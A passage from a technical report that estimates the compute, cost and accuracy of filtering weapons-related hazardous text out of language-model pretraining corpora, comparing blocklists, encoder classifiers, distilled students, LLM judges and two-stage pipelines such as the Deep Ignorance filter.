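| DeBERTaV3-base | 183 million | 366 million | 70,200 | 35,100 | about 7,910 |
| BERT-large | 330 million | 660 million | 54,400 | 27,200 | about 10,200 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | 790 million | 52,300 | 52,900 | about 5,250 |

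Parameter count is only a rough guide to speed. DeBERTaV3-base has about a quarter more parameters than ModernBERT-base but is more than four times slower on texts of mixed lengths. O'Brien and colleagues took their second-stage classifier from the ModernBERT family. Speeds also differ between test setups. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025) reports 98,100 tokens a second for BERT and 76,200 for ModernBERT on 512-token texts, a little over half the figures in the table.

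A classifier's speed does not depend on what it is trained to detect. *TabiBERT* (2025), which describes a Turkish model with the same architecture as ModernBERT, explains that throughput depends on the network's shape, the input, the software, the numerical precision and the hardware, but not on the values of the weights. Measurements from a scan for text quality are therefore a good guide to the compute needed to scan for hazardous text with an encoder of the same shape.

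Encoders also run on CPUs, but slowly. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), one CPU thread classified 82 product names a second with DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and 193,800 with a word-count model. Prices in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) imply that BERT used about 0.4 CPU-seconds per text. A billion texts would take about 120,000 CPU-hours, or $1,800 at the Nebius rate. Web pages longer than the tested texts would take more. DistilBERT cost about half as much as BERT and scored only 0.3 points lower on F1, so it is worth trying first.

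### The FineWeb-Edu scan

In 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, ran the best-known large scan with an encoder to find the most educational pages in the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama-3-70B first rated 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for their usefulness in teaching. (Hugging Face's online report, *FineWeb*, gives the number as 500,000.) The team then trained a linear model on 410,000 of these ratings, using vectors from Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, an encoder of about 110 million parameters that they left unchanged.

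Pages rated 3 or higher went into the new dataset, FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens. The scan took 6,000 H100-hours, or 400 per trillion tokens scanned. At $3.50 an hour, that is $1,400 per trillion, and a machine with eight H100s would scan a trillion tokens in about two days. Wang and colleagues compare these 6,000 hours with the 1,000 hours their fastText scan took, but their hours are for a machine with 80 CPUs. The fair comparison is cost, and fastText is about 17 times cheaper.

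The formula gives 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs for reading all 15 trillion tokens with 110 million parameters. Spread over 6,000 H100-hours, this is about 153 trillion operations a second on each GPU, or 15% of the peak. The true utilisation was probably lower, because the encoder accepts at most 512 tokens at a time. Unless the team split longer pages, the classifier scored only the first 512 tokens of each. In that case, if pages average 1,000 tokens, it read at most about half the text, and utilisation was below 8%.

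A more recent academic scan used about the same amount of compute. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a project at the French research institute Inria, rated 6.5 billion English web pages for quality with XLM-R base, a multilingual encoder. It cut every page at 512 tokens and processed 20,000 pages a second on 32 AMD MI250 processors. The scan took about 2,800 GPU-hours, or some 430 per billion pages. A billion French pages took about 800 GPU-hours, so the time per page can nearly double from one corpus to another even with the same classifier.

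The accuracy of FineWeb-Edu's classifier is harder to generalize to hazardous text. Its F1 score of 82% on held-out pages measures agreement with Llama's ratings. An F1 of 82% is also compatible with any recall from about 70% to 100%, depending on the precision. Godey and colleagues published enough detail to separate precision from recall. Their classifier, which sorts pages into low, medium and high quality, had an F1 of 75% but found only 63% of the low-quality pages, the rarest group.

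A hazard classifier would have lower precision than the FineWeb-Edu classifier, because hazardous pages are far rarer than educational ones, which made up about 8% of FineWeb. If the FineWeb-Edu classifier has a precision and recall of 82% each, a hazard classifier with the same false-positive and false-negative rates would flag about 1.6% of a corpus in which 0.1% of documents are hazardous, and only one in 20 flagged documents would be hazardous. It would also miss 18% of the hazardous documents, which is a bigger problem than the small loss from deleting 1.6% of the corpus.

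### How much of each page to read

Scoring only the first 512 tokens makes sense for educational value, because the quality of a well-written page is usually clear within a few paragraphs, but hazardous content can appear anywhere on a page. In a scientific article of average length, 512 tokens cover about a tenth of the text, roughly the title, the abstract and the start of the introduction. That would often be enough to identify a virology paper, but not to catch a dangerous protocol in the appendix of a harmless-looking thesis or a detailed reply far down a long forum thread.

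*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) measured how much a classifier improves when it reads more of each page. The classifier, HarmFormer, screens web pages for hate, sexual content, self-harm and other harms, but not for weapons knowledge. Increasing its input from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised recall from 79% to 81% and precision from 86% to 88%, a modest gain for up to twice the compute. Hateful or pornographic pages are usually recognizable from the top, so the gain could be much larger for technical documents. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for weapons-relevant text.

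To cover whole documents, a developer can split them into chunks of 512 tokens, score each chunk and use the highest score. Mendu and colleagues did this with chunks of 500 characters when they tested Perspective, an online service that scores text for toxicity. Processing the full text this way would take the FineWeb-Edu classifier at least 780 H100-hours (about $2,700) per trillion tokens, instead of 400. Overlapping the chunks by 50 tokens, to preserve context where the text is split, adds another 11% to the compute.

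Taking the highest score also makes false alarms more likely in long documents. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless chunks, and these errors are independent, it wrongly flags about 2% of harmless documents with ten chunks. The developer can raise the threshold for long documents, which lowers recall, or remove only the flagged chunk. Some experimental filters remove single tokens.

Newer encoders can read long documents without splitting them. ModernBERT compares tokens only within a 128-token window in two out of three layers, which avoids most of the extra computation for comparing tokens in long texts. In the RTX 4090 test, the smaller ModernBERT was 16% slower per token on texts of 8,192 tokens than on texts of 512. GTE-en-MLM, a comparable encoder without such windows, was 62% slower.

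### Padding and numerical precision

Two of the largest savings come from software settings and leave the model's judgements almost unchanged. BERT's speed halves on mixed lengths in the table above because about half of what the card processes is blank padding. Sorting documents by length avoids most of this waste, and newer software removes the padding altogether, which raised GTE-en-MLM's speed from 61,800 to 128,600 tokens a second on the same card.

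Numerical precision can make an even bigger difference. The H100's peak speed is about 67 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 989 trillion in 16-bit and roughly twice that in 8-bit. Common software libraries have often loaded encoders in 32-bit by default, so a group that never changes the setting may pay several times more than it needs to. Moving from 32 to 16 bits rarely changes scores noticeably, but moving to 8 bits can shift them slightly, so the developer should measure recall again at the chosen threshold. A scan with low utilisation will gain less than these ratios suggest, because arithmetic doesn't limit its speed.

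### Older graphics cards

Older GPUs can be more energy-efficient than newer ones for classification. Zschache and Hartwig ran several language models on clusters at two German universities and measured the energy needed to classify 189 short texts. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters used 5.9 watt-hours on H100s and 2.9 on the older A30 and V100 cards. The A30 was also faster than the H100, taking 21 seconds instead of 37. The H100 was more efficient for models that wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering.

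These models were far larger than an encoder, and the test was tiny. Each text with its instructions was probably no longer than about 300 tokens, so the H100 processed some 1,500 tokens a second, only 2% or 3% of its peak. A mostly idle card wastes energy, and a bigger card wastes more. A corpus scan can always supply full batches, so the H100 should be considerably more efficient there than in this test.

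An older card can use less energy than a newer one if it is kept busier. According to their specifications, an H100 at full speed performs about 1.4 trillion operations a second per watt, an A30 about 1.0 trillion and a V100 about 0.5 trillion. The A30 needs less energy than the H100 only if its utilisation is more than 1.4 times as high, and the V100 only if its utilisation is nearly three times as high. The A30 could quite possibly reach that threshold with a small encoder, because a small model keeps a small card busy more easily than a large one. A group can compare the cards by timing a sample on each, since Zschache and Hartwig found that energy use on a given system is almost proportional to running time.

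A university may already own older cards, in which case it doesn't have to wait for H100s to scan a corpus. Leipzig University's cluster in this study has 96 A30s. At 15% utilisation, an encoder of 110 million parameters would need about 2,500 A30-hours to process a trillion tokens in full, which is 26 hours on all 96 cards or 13 days on a single machine with eight. The encoder fits easily on one card, so each card can process its own share of the documents, and the cards don't need a fast network between them.

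### Several hazards in one scan

One classifier can score a document for biology, chemistry and cyber hazards at the same time, using a third of the compute of three separate classifiers. The encoder runs once per document, and each additional hazard needs only another scoring head of 769 parameters. HarmFormer, for example, has five heads on one encoder of 149 million parameters. Each head assigns one of three labels (safe, neutral discussion or harmful), so the five heads add only about 12,000 parameters, less than 0.01% of the total.

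Sharing an encoder can reduce accuracy if the encoder is trained for several tasks at once. Godey and colleagues first trained a classifier to predict both the quality of a page and its subject area. It judged quality less well than a classifier trained for quality alone, and its subject labels were unsatisfactory, so they abandoned the approach. HarmFormer's recall is 88% for sexual content but only 44% for hate and violence. Part of that gap comes from news reports of violence, which the model often mistakes for promotion of violence. A developer therefore has to check recall and set a threshold separately for each hazard.

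Leaving the encoder unchanged, as Hugging Face did, avoids the conflict because each head trains separately. The developer can also store each document's vector and reuse it. At two bytes per number, the vectors for a billion documents take up about 1.5 terabytes, which a disk can read in under an hour at 500 megabytes a second. Applying a new head to all of them takes about 1.5 trillion FLOPs, which a laptop can do in minutes. A group could then add a hazard category or correct its training labels without running the encoder over the corpus again. However, an encoder trained for general use may not separate hazardous from harmless virology as well as one adapted to that task.

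## Large language models as judges and as teachers of small classifiers

A general language model can judge documents without labelled examples. The developer gives it a description of what counts as hazardous, along with the document to judge. The model learned a good deal of biology, chemistry and programming in training, so it can often distinguish a protocol from a safety bulletin that uses the same phrases. But each verdict takes far more computation than an encoder's score, and over a billion documents the extra computation can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

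### One large model for the whole corpus

The most useful measurements come from *Essential-Web v1.0*, which reports how fast several models labelled web pages by topic, page type and quality. The table converts these speeds into GPU-hours for all 23.6 billion documents in the collection, and into dollars for the reference job of one billion documents. The dollar figures assume $3.50 per GPU-hour, as before, but Essential AI used AMD chips, which may rent for more or less. Long answers average 791 tokens and short ones 51.

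| Model and set-up | Documents per second per GPU | GPU-hours for 23.6 billion documents | Cost per billion documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, prompt, long answer | 0.54 | 12.1 million | $1.8 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompt, long answer | 0.62 | 10.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompt, long answer | 1.40 | 4.7 million | $690,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, no prompt, short answer | 6.30 | 1.0 million | $150,000 |
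| Qwen2.5-0.5B, prompt, long answer | 5.07 | 1.3 million | $190,000 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, prompt, short answer | 50.91 | 129,000 | $19,000 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, no prompt, short answer | 70.28 | 93,000 | $14,000 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, classification head | 189.23 | 35,000 | $5,000 |

The number in each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters. On Essential AI's 512 GPUs, Qwen2.5-32B would have taken just over a year to label the collection, and DeepSeek-V3 about 2.7 years. Essential AI instead used the half-billion-parameter model with no prompt and short answers. The labeling took about 90,000 GPU-hours, within 4% of the estimate based on measured speed, so the other rows are probably good estimates too.

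Serving software can affect compute cost as much as the choice of model. With an older version of the software, DeepSeek-V3 processed 0.14 documents a second instead of 0.54. At that speed, the scan would have taken 47 million GPU-hours. Essential AI had only the slower version when it chose a model to label its training sample, which was one reason it preferred Qwen2.5-32B.

A judge that only labels pages as hazardous or not would need less time than these models, which filled in many categories. The closest match is the row for Qwen2.5-32B with short answers, at about 44,000 GPU-hours per billion documents. The 2 × P × D formula gives almost exactly the same figure for a 32-billion-parameter model reading a trillion tokens on H100s at 40% utilisation. So even an efficient judge of this size costs about $150,000 per trillion tokens, roughly a hundred times as much as the FineWeb-Edu scan.

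### API prices

A group without GPUs can use an API to send its documents to a company that runs the model and charges by the token. Companies charge separately for input, the text the model reads, and output, the text it writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists a 50% discount on batch jobs, which the company processes when it has spare capacity, and OpenAI and Google give the same discount. A corpus scan can wait, so the table prices the reference job at November 2026 batch rates, assuming a ten-token verdict on each document.

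| Model | Batch price per million tokens, input / output | Reading the documents | Writing the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.05 / $0.25 | $50,000 | $2,500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.15 / $1.25 | $150,000 | $12,500 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.50 / $2.50 | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $1 / $5 | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $2 million | $100,000 |
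| GPT-6 Astra | $5 / $25 | $5 million | $250,000 |

The instructions cost extra because the model needs them with every document. If they are 1,000 tokens long, they double the input, which adds $50,000 even for the cheapest models. Companies charge much less for text they have recently processed and stored, a service called prompt caching. For GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price. If the instructions are always read from the cache, they add only about $5,000, and the whole scan costs about $57,500.

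Longer answers cost more. If GPT-6 Luna wrote 791 tokens per document, as Qwen2.5-32B did, the output would cost nearly $200,000, about four times as much as reading the documents. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and Google bills these reasoning tokens as output. A developer should turn the reasoning off, or limit it, unless a test on real documents shows that it improves the verdicts enough to justify the expense.

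Prices for the cheapest models have fallen fast. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI cut the standard input price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to 20 cents per million tokens, which implies an earlier price of about a dollar. By November, OpenAI charged 10 cents for its successor, GPT-6 Luna. Within months, the standard price of reading a trillion tokens with a model of this class fell from about $1 million to $100,000. Prices can also rise. Google Cloud set the price of Gemini 4 Argon to double on December 1, 2026, when a promotion ended.

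The cheapest API scan costs $57,500, less than half as much as running Qwen2.5-32B on rented GPUs. The comparison is a little unfair because the companies don't publish their models' sizes, and the cheapest ones may be smaller than 32 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have published how well these models recognise weapons-relevant text.

Using an API also creates two practical problems. To process a trillion tokens in a week, a group would have to send about 100 million tokens a minute, not counting instructions, which would probably require a special agreement with the provider. The provider's safeguards might also block some requests that contain weapons-relevant text, which is the most important text to classify. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own GPUs avoids both problems.

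### How distillation made the scan 50 times faster

In distillation, the large model labels only a sample of the corpus. The developer trains a small classifier to reproduce those labels, then uses it to scan the whole corpus. Hugging Face made its FineWeb-Edu classifier this way. Essential AI had Qwen2.5-32B label 104.6 million web pages and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 82 billion tokens of the labeled pages.

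The resulting classifier is 50 times faster than its teacher, but its smaller size accounts for little of this. Given the same prompt and allowed equally long answers, the small model was only 3.6 times as fast as its teacher, although it has one sixty-fourth of the parameters. Cutting the answers from 791 tokens to 51 made it ten times faster again, and removing the prompt added another factor of 1.4. In the table, Qwen2.5-32B with short answers and no prompt is faster than the half-billion-parameter model with long answers.

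Long answers are slow because a model must write them one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it, and the chip reloads the model's parameters from memory at every step. The model can process a document's tokens all at once because they already exist. The server shares each reload across many documents, but the chip still spends much of its time moving data. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the small model used less than 1% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed when it wrote long answers, about 6% with short ones and about 15% with a classification head, which writes nothing.

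To shorten the student's answers, Essential AI used a program to extract the labels from the teacher's long outputs before training, so the student learned to write only the labels. It removed the prompt by training the student on only documents and labels, without instructions. In tests, neither change noticeably reduced the quality of the labels. Removing the prompt saved only a factor of 1.4 because the server had already cached it.

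A classification head would have been another 2.7 times as fast, but Essential AI chose short written answers for its first version and hopes to try a head later. A hazard filter needs only a score, so the last row of the table applies, at about 1,500 GPU-hours, or $5,000, per trillion tokens.

At 1.40 documents a second per GPU, labelling the sample of 104.6 million documents takes about 21,000 GPU-hours, almost a quarter as much as the final scan. The true figure must be higher, since the team went through the sample twice to add more categories. Training the student took far less compute, 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs by the 6 × P × D formula, or about 170 H100-hours at 40% utilisation.

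Most of the labelling was probably unnecessary, because the researchers got similar agreement with as little as 12 billion training tokens. That is about 12 million documents, which Qwen2.5-32B could label in about 2,300 GPU-hours for roughly $8,000. A filter with one yes-or-no label should need fewer labelled documents. At the same speed, labelling the 460,000 pages that Hugging Face used would take about 90 GPU-hours.

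### What the student lost

*Essential-Web v1.0* measures label quality by agreement with two other language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It uses a variant of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between annotators, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two annotators agree on 90% of documents and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 0.75. The measure is lenient because each annotator may give a document two labels per category, and one shared label counts as agreement.

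The teacher's average kappa was 0.74, and the student's was about 0.72 (0.71 on 2,017 random pages and 0.73 on 871 science and technology pages). But the loss was very uneven, as these results for the random pages show.

| Category | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Broad topic | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Very fine topic | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Errors from text extraction | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Missing content | 0.66 | 0.48 |
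| Depth of reasoning | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Technical correctness | 0.52 | 0.72 |

On depth of reasoning and technical correctness, the student agreed with the two reference models much more than its teacher did. Without these two categories, average kappa on the random pages would have dropped from 0.77 to 0.69. The average can be good even when the student has barely learned one of the labels, which is another reason to check each hazard separately.

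Larger judges did not always score higher. Qwen2.5-72B reached 0.70, less than the 32-billion-parameter model, while DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.80. Qwen2.5-14B scored about 0.53. The half-billion-parameter model scored 0.00 when prompted directly, but it could do the task after training on a larger model's labels.

For a filter that looks for rare content, recall is more informative than average agreement. Essential AI chose 42 web addresses where nearly all pages are about mathematics and checked how many of those pages each method found. The teacher found 98.0% and the student 97.6%, on different samples of the web, and each labelled about 0.5% of all documents as mathematics. A simple fastText classifier found 74.6% at a threshold that kept 3.8% of the corpus, and 98.5% at one that kept 47.9%. Essential AI calls its fastText models simple baselines, and a carefully trained one would do better.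 Pages from dedicated mathematics sites are also easier to recognise than a single proof on a blog.

None of these labels marks a document as hazardous. The full list on Essential AI's *Essential-Web* page covers subject, type of knowledge, page type, extraction problems, quality and educational level. The subject codes follow a library system and stop at about the level of "algebra". Teacher and student both agreed with the reference models less often as topics became narrower, and deciding whether a virology page would help someone make a weapon requires a finer distinction than any of these codes. The 3% loss in agreement is therefore evidence that distillation works for topics, but only an encouraging sign that it would work for hazards.

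The stored labels could still reduce the work of hazard filtering. One category separates procedural knowledge (methods and techniques) from facts and concepts, so a group could use a simple query to select procedural pages in biology and chemistry and have a judge read only those. The group would have to measure how many hazardous pages carry other labels, since kappa for this category was only about 0.63.

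### Anthropic's filtering experiment

The most direct comparison of judges and small classifiers for weapons-related text comes from Anthropic. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested six ways of finding it:

- **A fine-tuned classifier.** They trained a small language model, much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, on documents labelled harmful or harmless.
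- **A prompted judge.** They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, a written set of rules and asked it to flag documents that broke them.
- **A second prompted judge.** This was also Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with rules that focused on a different aspect of these weapons.
- **Holdout loss.** They specialised a model in harmful text and compared how well it and the original model predicted each document. If the specialised model did much better, the document probably resembled the harmful text.
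- **fastText.** They trained a fastText model with phrases of up to two words.
- **Name matching.** They compiled a list of substances, agents and other names that call for extra caution, and scored each document by how densely these names occurred in it.

Holdout loss takes a lot of compute because two large models have to process every document. The researchers specialised one of the models in two ways, by training it further on harmful documents or by putting such documents in its prompt. fastText used orders of magnitude less compute than the fine-tuned classifier, and name matching used the least.

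Chen and colleagues had no labelled test set, so they made one with language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A version of the same model that had not been trained to refuse wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from the WMDP benchmark. On these documents, the prompted judge had an F1 score of 0.96 and the fine-tuned classifier 0.94. The team considered Sonnet too expensive to run on the whole pretraining corpus, so they used the small classifier to scan it.

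They then trained pairs of medium-sized models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. To keep the amount of data equal, they drew the filtered set from a larger pool. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the WMDP questions correctly and the filtered model 30.8%, each with an error of 0.4 points. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering cut the lead over guessing by one third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores for general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose did not drop significantly at the threshold they chose.

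A one-third reduction is modest, and the unfiltered model knew little of this material to begin with. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, filtering cut the model's lead over guessing by about 42% on the biology questions that were hardest to guess. The two experiments used different models, corpora and questions, so the difference in results is weak evidence of which filter was better.

Chen and colleagues also tried two combinations. Adding name matching to the fine-tuned classifier made no consistent difference, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents with those names. Running the fine-tuned classifier and then the prompted judge slightly increased hazardous knowledge, whereas the classifier alone had reduced it by one third. The increase may be due to chance, given the size of the errors, but the lack of any reduction is surprising because the judge's F1 score,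 the highest of any filter, suggested this combination would filter best.

The researchers suggest two reasons. Real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones on which the judge did so well, and harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from labelled examples. In the usual two-step filter, the judge reviews only documents that the classifier has flagged, and it can clear them but cannot flag others. If its rules are slightly too narrow, it puts hazardous documents back into the corpus.

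The synthetic test was a weak guide for several reasons. Every document was an answer to an exam question, written in much the same style by one family of models. The test had no forum threads, badly extracted tables or long articles with one dangerous paragraph, all of which appear on the web. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also judging text that it or a closely related model had written, which may have made the task easier. All the harmful documents directly answered questions about hazards, so the test contained few of the borderline cases on which a filter's performance depends. The researchers also checked samples of real documents that had been flagged and found the kind of content they wanted to remove. This supports the filter's precision but doesn't show how much harmful content it missed.

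The result shows that a higher F1 score on synthetic documents can go with a worse filter, so a group that pays for a judge needs better evidence than that score. It doesn't show that prompted judges are bad at this task in general, because it comes from one model, released in 2024, and a small number of prompts. Current models are much stronger, and examples of difficult documents in the prompt might have helped.

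### Where a judge earns its cost

A judge is affordable when it reads thousands or millions of documents instead of billions. At batch prices, labeling 500,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, with 1,000 tokens of instructions per document and no caching, would cost about $5,100 with GPT-6 Astra, $1,000 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $50 with GPT-6 Luna. The small classifier learns the judge's systematic mistakes along with its correct labels, so a developer has good reason to pay for the most accurate judge at this stage and to have experts check some of its labels.

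A random sample may contain too few hazardous documents to train a classifier. If one document in 1,000 is hazardous, a sample of 500,000 contains only about 500. To find 10,000 hazardous documents, the judge would have to read ten million, which would cost about $1,000 with GPT-6 Luna and $20,000 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. A developer can reduce the cost by sending the judge mainly documents that contain suspicious keywords. The sample should also include some random documents, because otherwise the training data will contain no hazardous pages that the keywords miss.

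Auditing costs less still. Checking 10,000 of the documents that a filter has passed would cost about $100 even with GPT-6 Astra, plus the experts' time.

The judge can also classify borderline documents, those that score close to the small classifier's threshold. If 1% of a billion documents are borderline, the judge processes ten million, which costs the same $1,000 to $20,000 as above. Anthropic's judge failed in this role, so a group should first have experts label a few hundred real borderline documents and compare the judge with the small classifier on them. If the judge isn't clearly better, lowering the classifier's threshold will catch more hazardous text and cost nothing.

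## Two-stage pipelines and what one of them cost

A keyword blocklist can scan a trillion tokens for about $10, but most of the documents it flags are harmless. A classifier with 400 million parameters flags fewer harmless documents but costs $2,000 or more. A two-stage pipeline runs the blocklist on every document and the classifier only on those the blocklist flags.

### Cost and recall of a pipeline

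Let c₁ be the cost per token of the first stage, c₂ that of the second, and e the escalated share, the fraction of tokens that the first stage passes to the second. For each token in the corpus, the pipeline costs on average

**c₁ + e × c₂.**

If a blocklist costs $10 per trillion tokens, a classifier costs $2,000, and 17% of the text is escalated to the classifier, the pipeline costs $350 per trillion tokens. The classifier accounts for $340 of that, so a faster matching program would save at most $10. A blocklist that flagged half as much text would nearly halve the total, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that refining their own blocklist would reduce compute this way.

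The escalated share in this formula is a share of tokens, because longer documents take more compute to classify. The share of documents escalated can be quite different.

Recall follows an equally simple rule:

**pipeline recall = r₁ × r₂,**

where r₁ is the fraction of all hazardous documents that the first stage flags, and r₂ is the fraction that the second stage flags among the hazardous documents that reach it.

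Suppose a corpus of one million documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones, and a blocklist flags 80,000 documents, including 950 of the hazardous ones. The blocklist has 95% recall and 1.2% precision. The classifier then flags 90% of the hazardous documents it receives, which is 855, and 1% of the harmless ones, which is about 790. The pipeline removes about 1,645 documents, 52% of them hazardous, and its recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%.

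The classifier raised precision from 1.2% to 52% but lowered recall somewhat. A lower threshold would bring recall back towards 95% but never above it, because the 50 hazardous documents that the blocklist missed never reach the classifier. Replacing the classifier with a large-model judge or a panel of virologists wouldn't raise that limit.

Multiplying published recall figures can give the wrong answer, because researchers usually test each filter on a full set of hazardous documents. A page full of technical terms is easy for a blocklist to catch and probably easy for a classifier too, so their misses overlap. If a blocklist finds 95% of hazardous documents and a classifier finds 90%, the pipeline's recall could be anywhere from 85%, if they never miss the same document, to 90%, if the classifier misses everything that the blocklist misses. The developer has to run the whole pipeline on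 one labelled set to measure its actual recall.

A developer can raise the 95% ceiling by running two cheap filters side by side and escalating any document that either one flags. Running fastText over a trillion tokens costs about $80. If fastText misses 20% of hazardous documents, the blocklist misses 5%, and the misses are independent, 1% get past both. The real figure would be higher because both filters depend on wording. Escalating more documents would also make the next stage more expensive.

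A pipeline can also have three stages. If the classifier reads 17% of the tokens and passes a tenth of these to a 32-billion-parameter judge, the judge costs $2,550, compared with $150,000 for the full trillion tokens, and the whole pipeline costs about $2,900. But each stage can miss hazardous documents, and three stages with 95% recall each catch only 86% of them. The judge may not improve accuracy either, since Anthropic's brought no improvement when it reviewed what a classifier had flagged.

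### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

The best-documented pipeline for filtering hazardous text comes from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. In this pipeline, O'Brien and colleagues first check every document against their blocklist. Documents with fewer than two matches make up over 90% of each corpus and stay in without further review. A 395-million-parameter classifier based on ModernBERT-large checks the rest.

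The researchers trained the classifier, a ModernBERT model, on 198,184 documents, about a third of them hazard-related. They updated all of the model's parameters instead of training only a scoring head. They also tried BERT and SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, but ModernBERT did better, probably because it can take in 8,192 tokens at once. The program scores longer documents one chunk at a time and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105.

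That is a very low threshold. If classifier scores were reliable probabilities, which they aren't, a 1% chance that one chunk is hazardous would be enough to delete the document. In the final-phase corpus, the classifier confirmed a little over half of the blocklist's flags at this threshold, and would have confirmed about a fifth at 0.5. In the main corpus, a threshold of 0.5 would have kept about 31 million web pages that the blocklist alone would remove.

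The only web pages in this classifier's training data were ones the blocklist had flagged, so nobody knows how well it judges the other 92%. To safely drop the blocklist and run the classifier on everything, a group would first need to train it on examples from that 92%.

O'Brien and colleagues did not always use both stages. Their strong filter removes every document the blocklist flags, which takes no GPU time. Their weak filter uses the blocklist alone on the main corpus and both stages on the final-phase corpus, where scientific papers are common and a false alarm is more likely to delete something useful. To keep the amount of scientific text similar, they replaced removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. They also tried both stages on both corpora, and the models from all these versions scored similarly on proxy knowledge.

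### The FLOP account

The published FLOP account covers the version that uses the most compute, with both stages on both corpora.

| Job | FLOPs | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling web pages with Llama 3.3 70B | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 17% |
| Writing synthetic examples with Llama 3.3 70B | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 51% |
| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 2% |
| Scanning flagged documents in the main corpus | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 27% |
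| Scanning flagged documents in the final-phase corpus | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 3% |
| Total | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | 100% |

Training one model took 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs, so filtering added 0.83%. Scanning accounts for only 0.25%, and the rest went into building the classifier, which a developer does once. The paper's main text attributes the full 0.83% to the ModernBERT filtering. The weak filter leaves out the classifier scan of the main corpus, which lowers the filtering total to 1.92 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 0.61%.

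The one-off compute was about 70% of the total here, but that share shrinks as the corpus grows. Scanning took about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs per trillion tokens, so with the same classifier and escalation rate, the one-off compute would be 57% of the total for one trillion tokens and 12% for ten trillion.

The largest entry in the table, for rewriting papers as lectures, articles and exams, is also the least certain because O'Brien and colleagues are inconsistent about which model they used. They name Llama 3.1 8B when describing the rewriting, but the 70-billion-parameter model in the FLOP table and in their post on the work. If they used the smaller model, the rewriting took about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and filtering added only about 0.45% to training compute. Their account also omits the extraction of blocklist terms, which would add about 4% to the total by the rough estimate given earlier, and the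 trials with BERT and SciBERT, which would add a little more.

ModernBERT-large needs 790 million FLOPs per token by the 2 × P × D formula, so the 6.92 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs used to scan the main corpus suggest that the blocklist escalated about 88 billion tokens, or a little over 17% of the corpus. The blocklist flagged only 8.4% of the documents, so the average flagged document would have about 2,500 tokens, twice the corpus average. That is plausible, because longer documents are more likely to reach two blocklist hits.

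This is an inference, and the figures may have another explanation. The same calculation for the final-phase corpus puts nearly 20% of the tokens in 9.4% of the documents. In both corpora, the share of tokens is about 2.1 times the share of documents, which would be a surprising coincidence given that one consists of web pages and half of the other is papers, encyclopedia entries and exercises.

The researchers may instead have assumed that flagged documents have average length and counted about 4.16 FLOPs per parameter for each token, exactly half of the 8.32 they measured in training. These assumptions reproduce the figure for the main corpus to three digits and the other figure to within about 1%. In that case, we can't infer the length of flagged documents from their account. Flagged documents are still probably longer than average, so 17% is a sensible figure for planning, but a group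 should measure the share on a sample of its own corpus.

### Why the scan took so many GPU-hours

In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 H100s. That is 2,880 GPU-hours, or about $10,000 at $3.50 per GPU-hour. Training one model took 15,632 GPU-hours, or about $55,000. Filtering used less than 1% as many FLOPs as training but about 18% as many GPU-hours. A group that budgets from the FLOP figure would expect to pay about $450 and could end up paying more than 20 times that.

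The version that O'Brien and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 gives the same running time, and neither version divides it into stages. The footnote describes the run as "end-to-end", which in the FLOP account means filtering both the main corpus and the final-phase corpus. Here it could also mean everything from loading the files to saving the results. The reported time probably doesn't include using Llama to label and write examples, though the wording doesn't rule that out.

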